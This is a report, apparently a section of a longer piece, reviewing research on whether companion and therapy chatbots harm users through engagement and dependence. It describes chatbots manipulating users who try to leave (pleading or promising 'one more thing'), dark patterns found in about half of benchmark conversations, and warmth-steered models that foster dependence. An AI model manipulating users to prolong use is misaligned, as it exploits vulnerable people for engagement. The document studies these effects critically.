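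Designed features and learned behaviour need different remedies. A designed feature stays the same until someone changes it. Character.AI's staff could rewrite the deletion screen in an afternoon, and anyone could check the result with a screenshot. To fix learned behaviour, the company has to change the model's training or instructions, or have the app recognise a goodbye and send a fixed neutral reply. It then has to test many conversations, because the same chatbot may accept one user's goodbye and plead with the next user to stay.

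Flourish's 200 replies without manipulation are good evidence that its rate of manipulation is below about 1.5%, but not that it is zero. If a chatbot manipulates users in a share *p* of goodbyes, the chance of seeing no cases in 200 is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. In an app that receives 100,000 goodbyes a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 1,500 manipulative replies a day. The company would also have to repeat the test for each new model, since retraining can bring the behaviour back.

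Many features combine interface design with behaviour the model learned. Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 instances of apps presenting characters as human. Of these, 67 were in the interface, 84 were in text or images from the model, and 20 were in a mix the researchers couldn't separate. General chatbots also have learned features of this kind. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites the DarkBench benchmark, which detected dark patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models.

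### Whether break reminders work

Some companies have instead added features that encourage users to leave. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced reminders during long ChatGPT sessions, without publishing any results. According to *ChatGPT will soon remind you to take a break* (Kumar, 2025), users see a message saying that they have been chatting for a while, followed by the question "is this a good time for a break?"

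The closest evidence comes from social media and phones, and most of it is discouraging. TikTok tested a prompt that appeared after 60 minutes of use in a day. Average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to court documents described in Michigan Public's *Inside the TikTok documents* (2024). A project manager had written, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent," and said the real aim was to improve public trust. TikTok said the coverage took outdated documents out of context.

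Reminders to take a break may increase use. The University of Mississippi's *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* (2025) describes research in which people who were less sceptical of advertising responded to TikTok's break reminders and time limits by opening the app more and staying longer. They saw the company as more authentic for offering these features. Sceptical users mostly ignored the reminders. An AI companion that suggests a rest could have the same effect, since it would seem to care.

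When reminders do help, the benefit may not last. In *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025), participants who saw notifications about their own usage cut their phone time by 6%, from about 41.4 hours a week to 39. The week after the notifications stopped, their phone time rose to 42.4 hours.

A short wait before an app opens looks more promising. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a field experiment with 280 people in which a brief pause, with the option to turn back, reduced app openings by 57% over six weeks. The 57% isn't directly comparable with TikTok's 1.4%, because one study counted openings and the other minutes, and people who join such an experiment may already want to cut down. But the timing probably matters, because a pause before opening lets people decide whether to start, whereas a prompt an hour into a chat interrupts a conversation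 they may care about.

Designers also have stronger options. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists a dialogue box that makes people choose after 20 minutes whether to exit or continue, and a screen that gradually fades after prolonged unintended use. Repeating a weak warning is unlikely to be a good substitute. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a trial of risk warnings inside ChatGPT and Claude, recommends limiting redundant ones. However, participants saw the warnings for only about a week, and the trial didn't establish that the warnings changed anyone's behaviour.

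Reminders that the chatbot isn't human, which some laws now require, are based on a different theory, that people get attached because they forget what they are talking to. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a communication researcher interviewed in *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), says there is no clear evidence that such reminders prevent attachment, because people who feel close to chatbots generally know what they are. She adds that some people confide in a chatbot because it can't judge them as a person would, so the reminder could encourage the disclosures that deepen attachment. It could also distress someone who has no other company. Shen thinks the reminders could help, since some users do forget that the chatbot isn't real. Both could be right about different users, which is a reason to test the wording before showing it to everyone every few hours.

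The chatbot can also counteract a break reminder. If a user follows the reminder and says goodbye, the character may reply that it has just one more thing to tell them, the tactic that kept people longest in the experiments.

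## What companion use does to users over time

It is hard to establish whether chatting for longer makes users' lives worse. People who are already lonely may chat the most, so heavy users can be worse off than light users even if the chatbot has had no effect on them. Randomised experiments avoid this problem, but most have lasted a month or less. Studies that follow users for a year can detect slower effects, but they let people choose how much to chat.

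### What the OpenAI and MIT trial could show

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the best-known experiment, a four-week trial of ChatGPT that researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran with 981 people. They randomly assigned participants to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to an engaging one, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

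None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. An earlier version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported some effects, so accounts that rely on it may attribute differences to voice or topic that the revised analysis doesn't support.

The trial's better-known result is that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. But Fang and colleagues didn't randomise the amount of use, so this is a correlation. Suppose 200 of 1,000 participants have a bad month, which raises their loneliness scores by 4 points and leads them to chat for 15 minutes a day. The other 800 chat for 5 minutes a day, and their scores don't change. The heavy users would finish the month lonelier even if the chatbot had no effect on anybody. Adjusting for how lonely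 people were at the start wouldn't remove this difference, because the bad month came afterwards.

The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT left people better or worse off than they would have been without it.

*Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* describes both the trial and an accompanying analysis, led by Jason Phang of OpenAI, of how people use ChatGPT outside the laboratory. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, cite that analysis as evidence that emotional conversations come mainly from the more engaged users. The same two explanations are possible here. Heavy use may deepen people's feelings about the chatbot, or people who want emotional support may use it more.

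### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

To find out whether a chatbot's own behaviour creates attachment, researchers have to vary that behaviour and keep everything else the same. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this with Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activations that pushes its replies in a chosen direction. They could set its strength anywhere from −1, which made the chatbot cold and formal, to +1, which made it most relationship-seeking, so that it joked, simulated emotions, talked about itself and showed an interest in the relationship.

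They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths. Each person talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about emotional and personal matters or about UK politics.

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to have more of it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a person can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the formal ones on scales from 0 to 100.

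| What participants rated | Average difference | Change over the month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The difference shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Stable |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell in every group, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in every group, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
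| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

The warmer chatbots lost much of their appeal over time, while people grew sadder about leaving them. Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings from single conversations, the kind companies usually train on, overstate how much people will like a relationship-seeking chatbot later.

There is a gap between liking and wanting, but it is easy to exaggerate. Even in the last session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the formal ones. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and some sadness is normal when a daily routine ends.

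Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth strength of about 0.5, and the most effusive version put people off. A company that made its chatbot warmer until engagement stopped rising would therefore end up close to the level that produces the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3.

Giving the chatbot memory of earlier chats, by contrast, had little effect on how much people liked it or felt attached to it. One reason may be that relationship-seeking versions with no memory still gave people the impression of being remembered.

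Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. Wanting rose while liking fell for 23%, which they treat as a sign of dependency forming. But wanting rose for 68% of all participants and liking fell for 41%, so if the two were unrelated, 28% (0.68 × 0.41) would show both. The observed share is lower, so it isn't evidence that an unusual number of people were becoming dependent. The pattern also doesn't show that anyone had tried to cut down or given anything up.

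Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a formal one, one more person developed the pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. When the relationship-seeking chatbot also discussed emotional topics, which is closer to how people use companion apps, there was one more for every 11 people, or about 9 points.

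Participants' wellbeing hardly changed. Relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood just after a chat by about 2.5 points, but this benefit faded. After a month, the difference in emotional health between the relationship-seeking and formal groups was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. People who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th.

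People who talked about their feelings every day were no worse off than a separate group of 1,506 people who had a single conversation and were surveyed a month later. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that emotional chats didn't harm people directly but took up time they could have spent on something better. They didn't randomly assign people to the daily or the single-conversation study, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

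### Relief after a chat and loneliness weeks later

Companion chatbots can make people feel less lonely for a while. The main evidence is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026), which followed people for a week at most. Moen's review of the evidence, *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (2026), reports that in experiments of this kind, a short session with a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Suh and colleagues add that the relief was greatest when users felt the chatbot had heard them.

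24.kg's *Ученые доказали способность ИИ-компаньонов снижать чувство одиночества* reports that researchers at Durham, Cardiff and Manchester universities came to a similar view after five studies with 1,447 people in Britain and the United States. Chatbots reduced loneliness when users felt listened to and accepted. They helped most during temporary upheavals such as moving house or trouble at work, which suggests that companion apps best suit people who need them only for a short time.

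An evening of relief is worth having, especially for someone with nobody to call, but it would be a mistake to expect it to last. A survey taken a month after someone last used a companion app wouldn't detect that relief, even if it was useful at the time.

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues tested whether daily relief reduces loneliness overall. In their experiment, described in SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), nearly 300 first-semester university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting daily with a very supportive chatbot, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

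The human partner had an advantage that no chatbot could match, since a fellow first-year on the same campus might become a friend. The comparison fairly reflects what people can offer each other, but the result may not apply to people who are housebound or work nights. The students also hadn't sought out an AI companion, and people who do may benefit more from one.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. Overall, the chatbot made no significant difference to their social health or relationships.

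*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a much larger experiment from the economics network CESifo that tracked more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. The experiment found that talking to a chatbot could be pleasant but could also leave people lonelier.

Both results could be correct. A simple comparison of two equal groups totalling 183 people is likely to detect an effect only if it is at least about 0.4 standard deviations, whereas one with 12,000 people could detect an effect of about 0.05. The French study would therefore detect a small increase in loneliness that the smaller one would miss. Such an increase would matter little to a typical user, but it could add up across a service with hundreds of millions of users.

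### What happened when people stopped

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of taking AI assistants away, whereas most trials give people a chatbot. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

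People who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 44th. Their emotional state and general wellbeing didn't improve significantly.

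About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection, so these weren't companion users. Zhao and colleagues think that AI displaces the small exchanges that come with asking somebody for help. Some participants said that during the break they asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. If losing those exchanges can make people slightly lonelier, a chatbot could affect someone's social life without any emotional bond, and a test for emotional dependence would not detect that effect.

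The evidence has some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus, while the others could earn $5.71. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues found similar results when they adjusted for the dropouts. The main effect on loneliness was small and only just significant (p = 0.028).

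The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that heavy use caused the loneliness associated with it in the OpenAI and MIT trial. If each extra hour of ChatGPT made people lonelier, those who used it most should have gained most from stopping, but time spent per day made no difference to the benefit. People who had held an account for longer did gain more, perhaps because AI had become a bigger part of their routines.

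### Surveys and year-long studies

Much of the evidence on people who use dedicated companion apps is observational. In the Stanford study *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 adult Character.AI users. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. The minority who came mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users, by 0.48 on a standardised scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). This association was stronger among those who used the app intensively and those who told the chatbot a lot about themselves. In general, however, more intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing.

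A survey taken at one moment can't show whether companion use came before low wellbeing or after it. Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to come for companionship, so their low wellbeing may have led them to the app. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse, but the data can't establish this, because people may equally have opened up because they felt bad. The survey does give some reason to doubt that chatbots make up for missing friends, since people with small social networks had lower wellbeing whether or not they used the app for companionship.

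In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn tried to establish whether chatbot use or loneliness comes first. If chatbot use rises before loneliness does, loneliness is less likely to have caused the use. Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*, 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four.

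The result depended on the measure of loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict how connected they felt afterwards.

These results fit a vicious circle in which lonely people turn to chatbots and become a little lonelier. They also fit a simpler explanation, that the single question picks up passing moods. Even if chatbot use clearly came before loneliness, that wouldn't prove it was the cause, because a divorce could lead someone to use a chatbot first and make them lonely later. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* calls the study exploratory, which seems right.

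Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used Reddit posts to compare Replika users with similar people who didn't use it. They gathered posts from the year before and the year after each person first wrote in a Replika forum. The final analysis covered nearly 2,000 active users, according to Verkkouutiset's *Romanttinen suhde tekoälyyn voi etäännyttää ihmissuhteista*. The comparison groups were people who wrote about general chatbots, people who wrote about voice assistants and people who wrote about neither. The method, called difference-in-differences, estimates

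effect = change among Replika users − change among comparison users

If the share of posts containing lonely language rose from 4% to 7% among Replika users and from 4% to 5% in a comparison group, the estimated effect would be 2 percentage points. Subtracting the comparison group's change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a bad winter.

After users started posting about Replika, they wrote more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups did. They also wrote more about grief and about other people. In interviews, 18 companion users described emotional support and a safe place to practise difficult conversations, but also over-reliance and withdrawal.

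The method works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without Replika. That is doubtful if people download a companion when their lives are starting to go wrong. A forum where others discuss loneliness may also make people more willing to write about their own. The posts used to identify users date from January 2023 onwards, a period that includes Replika's removal of erotic role-play, so some of the sadness may be a reaction to that change. Yuan's team doesn't consider the results conclusive about whether emotional reliance on AI helps or harms people.

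Suh and colleagues looked for early warnings of problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with people's lives. They surveyed 114 American adults in August 2025, a year after asking them why they used AI. Those who had given escape or company as even a minor reason scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of problematic use than those who hadn't. Emotional use accounted for 60% of the link between these motives and problematic use, while frequency of use accounted for 18%.

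Those percentages probably overstate how well emotional use predicts problematic use. The researchers measured both in the same survey, with overlapping questions: one was about using AI to manage feelings, and the problematic-use scale covers turning to it to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Problematic use was also rare, with only seven people scoring above the scale's midpoint. The researchers hadn't measured it at the start of the study, so some of those seven may already have had it.

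The participants had earlier taken part in a 2024 experiment, in which researchers asked some of them to discuss emotional matters with a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, while others carried on as usual. A year later, the two groups didn't differ significantly in problematic use. The groups were small, at 69 and 45 people, but the result suggests that a few weeks of emotional chats don't usually cause a lasting problem in adults who wouldn't have sought them out.

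### Teenagers

The experiments above studied adults or university students, so evidence on younger users comes mostly from what they write about themselves. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that an AI classifier had judged likely to come from people aged 13 to 17. The posts described comfort, a chance to explore identity and practice for real relationships, but also dependence, chatbots taking the place of friends, and trouble at school.

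The young people who wrote these posts could feel guilt, obligation or grief even when they knew the character was artificial. This counts against the theory behind reminders that a chatbot isn't human, at least for this group. Outages and model changes could also cause distress, because users experienced them as something happening to a relationship.

Like the adults' posts about chatbot addiction, these posts can't show how common the problem is. The researchers searched for words about attachment, distress and overuse, then told the AI that extracted quotations to prioritise subjects such as dependence and difficulty stopping. The classifier also estimated age from clues such as mentions of parents and exams, and nobody verified the estimates.

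There is good reason to be more cautious with teenagers, since they are still learning to handle disagreement and rejection, and a chatbot that always gives way offers little practice. But it is unknown whether a month with a companion affects a 14-year-old more than a 40-year-old. In the study by Suh and colleagues, older participants reported more problematic use, though only three of the 114 participants were under 26.

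### Who is most at risk

People with few close relationships who use a chatbot for emotional support seem most at risk. They are more likely to seek companionship from it, and in the steering experiment, emotional conversations made participants rely on the chatbot more. Fang and colleagues also found more dependence among people who trusted the chatbot and felt socially drawn to it. These patterns don't reliably identify which individuals are at risk. In the small study by Suh and colleagues, neither loneliness nor a mental health condition at the start predicted problematic use a year later.

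Time spent is a poorer guide to outcomes. More time went with worse outcomes in the OpenAI and MIT trial and better ones among Character.AI users, partly because the studies measured use differently. Fang and colleagues looked at how much people used the chatbot, while Zhang and colleagues adapted a Facebook questionnaire that also asks how much the service matters to the user. Character.AI also has many users who come for entertainment, and their enjoyment can outweigh the lower wellbeing of those who come for company.

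The average effects on wellbeing in these experiments are close to zero, but that doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people. If a chatbot made 2% of its users worse off by one standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations. That is well within the margin of error of the steering experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants. Rarer problems are even harder to detect. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment, which would be about three people in a trial of that size.

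Studies of loneliness seem to disagree partly because they measured effects at different times and used different comparisons. A chatbot can improve someone's mood for an evening without changing how lonely they feel two weeks later. Kirk and colleagues found that warm and cold chatbots had the same effect on wellbeing, but that comparison couldn't show whether both kinds made people slightly lonelier than having no chatbot. Zhao and colleagues could detect such an effect because their participants stopped using AI altogether.

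None of these experiments randomly assigned established companion-app users to stop or continue. That would be the most direct test, but the users most important to study would be hard to recruit. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and anyone deeply attached to a companion would probably have declined.

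## Coaching and therapy apps, where leaving can mean success

A usage log records anyone who stops using a coaching app as a lost user, whatever their reason for leaving. They may no longer need the app because they have slept well for a month or got through an exam they were dreading, or they may have given up after three days because the advice was useless.

Continued use is just as ambiguous as leaving. Eri Petherbridge, a psychology student interviewed in Hindustan Times' *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It*, was seeing a therapist three times a week when the therapist suggested a chatbot for support between sessions. She now uses two, including Ash, and sees the therapist less often. She may need less therapy, or the chatbots may be replacing better care.

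Suppose four people download the same app for low mood. The PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire, scores their depressive symptoms from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more suggests at least moderate depression, and a drop of 5 points is usually enough to matter to the patient.

| User | PHQ-9 at the start | PHQ-9 on day 30 | Still using the app? | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ines | 15 | 6 | No | Learned to plan her days and no longer needs the app |
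| Karl | 15 | 16 | No | Found the advice useless and left in the first week |
| Mona | 15 | 8 | Yes | Does a short exercise most mornings |
| Joe | 15 | 19 | Yes | Opens the app every night and has stopped ringing his brother |

Day-30 retention is 50%. Half of the users are better, but they are not exactly the same half who stayed. If the company sends Ines reminders until she comes back, retention rises to 75% and nobody's mood improves. If it helps Joe recover and he deletes the app, retention falls to 25% while the share who are better rises to 75%. A team that judged changes by retention would keep the reminders and scrap the change that helped Joe.

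Joe may be dependent on the app, or his mood may have worsened for some other reason and the app may be helping him cope at night. The table and his usage log aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Why retention still matters

Most people leave mental-health apps before the apps could help them much. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) examined 93 Android apps using real-world usage data from 2017 and 2018. The median app kept 3.9% of its new users to day 15 and 3.3% to day 30.

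Those figures count only people who opened the app on that exact day, so they miss many who use it once a week. But even if all remaining users opened it only weekly, they would make up about 7 × 3.3%, or 23%, of the original users, so at least three quarters had left or hardly used the app.

Breathing-exercise apps had a median day-30 retention of zero. Their users probably included both people who had learned to do the exercise without a phone and people who had never learned it.

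Other studies give higher figures. *Did Usage of Mental Health Apps Change during COVID-19?* reports that 37% of users in 2019 and 31% in 2020 used their apps for 21 days from their start date. It counted use differently, so the higher figures don't show that retention had improved. In a pilot trial of Mello, an app for young people with depression or anxiety, 17 of 29 users were still active in the sixth week, according to *A Personalized, Transdiagnostic Smartphone Intervention (Mello) Targeting Repetitive Negative Thinking*. Baumel and colleagues warn that trials inflate an app's retention, because researchers stay in touch with participants and often pay them to complete assessments.

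*Operationalizing Engagement With an Interpretation Bias Smartphone App Intervention* lists several reasons why people stop using an app, including having got what they needed, loss of novelty, and technical faults. Early departures are more likely to be failures. Baumel and colleagues cite MoodGym, an online course for depression that fewer than 1% of open-access users completed. A company that ignored retention might never notice such losses.

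### Enough use to get the result

Health app researchers have a better target than maximum use, called effective engagement. *Developing and Evaluating Digital Interventions to Promote Behavior Change in Health* (Michie, Yardley and colleagues, 2017) defines this as enough use to achieve the intended outcome. One thorough session may be enough to teach some people a skill or start a habit, while others may need brief prompts for years. The paper recommends that developers test how much use each product requires.

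*Digital Lifestyle Interventions to Support Healthy Gestational Weight Gain* distinguishes digital engagement, which is using the app, from behavioural engagement, which is doing what the app teaches. People usually need digital engagement to get started, but once they have formed the habit, behavioural engagement is a better sign of success. Someone who deletes a coaching app but keeps walking every morning is still behaviourally engaged.

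A company could find out how many sessions of a sleep programme users need by randomly offering new users two, four, six or eight. If their scores improved by an average of 1, 3, 5 and 5 points respectively, six sessions would be enough for the typical user, and the last two would increase engagement without any added benefit.

Comparing users who chose different amounts of use would be much less informative. People may leave early because they recovered quickly, which makes light use look good, or because they lost hope, which makes it look bad. *The Effectiveness of Technology-Based Strategies to Promote Engagement With Digital Interventions* cites a trial in which people who logged in more often to a stop-smoking programme were more likely to quit smoking. It points out that people who changed for other reasons might credit the programme and therefore keep using it.

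### What trials found about use and symptoms

The best-known trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College had trained on dialogues written by experts. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks. They could still use it for the next four weeks, but the prompts stopped.

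The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives the average falls in PHQ-9 scores:

| Time since the start | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot. The headline figure in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) is a 51% reduction in symptoms of depression. Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, since by week eight the people on the waiting list had improved by just over half as much as those with Therabot. The difference between the groups is therefore more informative, though part of it may come from the expectation of getting better, because everyone knew which group they were in.

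Participants used Therabot for an average of about six hours over the study. Character.AI reports average use of two hours a day, which adds up to six hours in three days. A therapy chatbot can apparently be useful with far less engagement than a companion app gets. It may need staff, however, since Heinz and colleagues had to step in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies.

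More use doesn't reliably bring more benefit. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, compared a chatbot app from their company, Limbic, with a digital workbook that taught the same material. The analysis covered 531 American adults. Over six weeks, the app group opened their material 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long on it, yet anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups. Anxiety fell more among people who chose the app's guided sessions, but they may have been more motivated from the start.

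Sekizawa and colleagues (2026) found much the same in a larger Japanese trial, *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*. They randomly assigned 1,187 adults to an online course with automated feedback, the same course without it, or a waiting list. The feedback came from older language software, not a modern chatbot. It raised the odds of taking part in a given week by 23%, enough to lift a participation rate of 50% to about 55%. Depression scores didn't differ significantly between the groups at the end of the course or three months later. In an exploratory analysis, sympathetic messages predicted who kept taking part, but practical advice didn't.

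Use can also fall while people get better. *A Conversational Agent (PracticePal)* describes a pilot in rural India in which 30 people used a chatbot during a short course of treatment for depression. They chatted less often and more briefly as the course went on, while their average PHQ-9 depression score fell from 13.2 to 3.8. A company that measured only minutes of use would have seen the decline in use and missed the improvement. The pilot had no comparison group, so the treatment may not account for all of that improvement.

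### Dependence, and what happens after people stop

The Therabot, Limbic and Japanese trials didn't measure emotional dependence as an outcome. Heinz and colleagues measured therapeutic alliance, the trust and collaboration between a patient and a therapist, and found it comparable to that in ordinary outpatient therapy. A strong alliance usually helps treatment, but a high score can't show whether a patient could manage without the chatbot.

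Dartmouth reports that participants often started conversations themselves and used the app more at difficult times, such as the middle of the night. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, hadn't expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend". Heinz counted continued use among the technology's advantages. Both may be right to welcome this, since therapists are rarely available at night. But the same pattern could come from people who no longer try to calm themselves without the app, and the trial had no measure to distinguish such dependence from helpful use.

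Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring attachment in their study of Ash, *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*. They used a scale of how much users keep the chatbot in mind when they aren't using it. One item is about trying to solve problems the way the user and Ash worked on them, which sounds like a skill the user has kept after the session. Another is about wanting Ash to be proud of them, which sounds more like attachment. A single total would mix the two, so a company would do better to report them separately.

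According to *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study*, a Hemingway Report newsletter article about the Ash study, users tended to disengage once they had improved, including those who had internalised Ash's presence. This is encouraging if it holds up. But Hull and colleagues analysed only 305 of the 1,808 user records they reviewed, and one condition for inclusion was completing at least one follow-up, so anyone who left early without answering is missing.

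The study also had no control group. Depression, anxiety and loneliness all fell, and the gains held at week 10, but the Therabot waiting list shows how much people can improve without the product. Even among the 305, the analysis classed 147 as non-responders.

There is very little evidence on whether the benefit lasts after use stops. Therabot's users kept their access until the final assessment at week eight, so their results don't show whether the benefit would have lasted without it. The Limbic trial covered only the six weeks of use. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports a two-week trial of a generative version of Woebot, with no follow-up. The Japanese trial followed up with participants three months after a course ended, but its software was much simpler than a chatbot that can talk about anything.

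### What the products aim for

Slingshot AI says it built Ash to let users leave. HLTH (2025) reports that Slingshot's clinicians fine-tuned the model to know when to challenge users and when to end conversations. A further stage uses reinforcement learning to improve each user's experience. This stage may or may not support the clinicians' work, depending on the reward. Hull and colleagues also describe personalised conversation starters, shown after each chat to encourage future use. These starters could help someone continue with a plan, or bring back someone who had finished.

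Wysa is more structured. *The Digital Mirror* describes it as helpful for stress, anxiety and sleep loss, and better than Woebot at providing specific exercises. An app built around exercises can count how many are completed, which is closer to its purpose than counting minutes but still measures use. Earkick has an explicit policy on engagement. Its co-founder Karin Andrea Stephan told The National in *They couldn't find a therapist, so they built one* (2026) that the app isn't there to make people addicted and always tries to reconnect them with real life. The article gives no usage or outcome data to show whether it succeeds.

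Woebot, one of the earliest therapy chatbots, closed for reasons that had little to do with retention. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reports that the maker emailed users in April 2025 to say the app would retire on 30 June. In *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, Aguilar (2025) reports that the founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) requirements for marketing authorisation. The FDA also hadn't explained how developers should test products built on large language models. Slingshot AI's slides on the FDA's website describe Ash as a "consumer wellbeing app". A company that avoids claiming to treat an illness may also avoid a legal requirement to prove that its users get better.

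### How a coaching app could measure success

The Ash study included a measure that suits coaching well. In Goal Attainment Scaling, users name their own goals at the start and later rate their progress. Hull and colleagues asked for three goals, each with an importance from 0 to 3, and used a progress scale from 1 (no progress) to 4 (achieved and solid). One simple way to combine the answers is

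goal score = Σ [importance × (progress − 1)/3] / Σ importance

Suppose someone wants to sleep through the night (importance 3, progress 4), see a friend every week (3, 2) and exercise (1, 1). Their score, weighted by importance, is (3 × 1 + 3 × ⅓ + 1 × 0)/7, or 57%. The score can rise after the user leaves the app, and an extra hour of chat doesn't raise it. The company should keep the original goals on record, since a chatbot could otherwise improve its results by talking people into easier goals.

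Symptom questionnaires allow comparisons between users, but only if people who have left also answer. If 1,000 people start, 200 complete the PHQ-9 on day 30 and 140 of those are better, the app's true success rate could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the other 800 improved, to 94%, if all of them did. Offering to pay a random 100 of the 800 to answer would narrow that range a lot and cost far less than following up with all of them.

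The survey could also ask whether people had used what they learned without opening the app, for example by doing a breathing exercise on the bus. Participants in Limbic's trial reported how likely they were to arrange to see a therapist in the next three months, which usage logs also don't record. A fall in that likelihood could mean people no longer needed a therapist, so it would have to be read alongside their symptoms.

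A company could test whether users can manage without its app by offering a planned ending to a random half of those who reach their goals. The ending would include a last session that reviews what worked, a check-in a month later and the option to return at any time. The other half would carry on as before. If both groups were doing equally well three months later, the extra use would have been unnecessary. If the first group had relapsed more often, some people probably still needed support, and the company could find out who. People with recurring depression may reasonably use an app for years, so returning shouldn't count as a failure.

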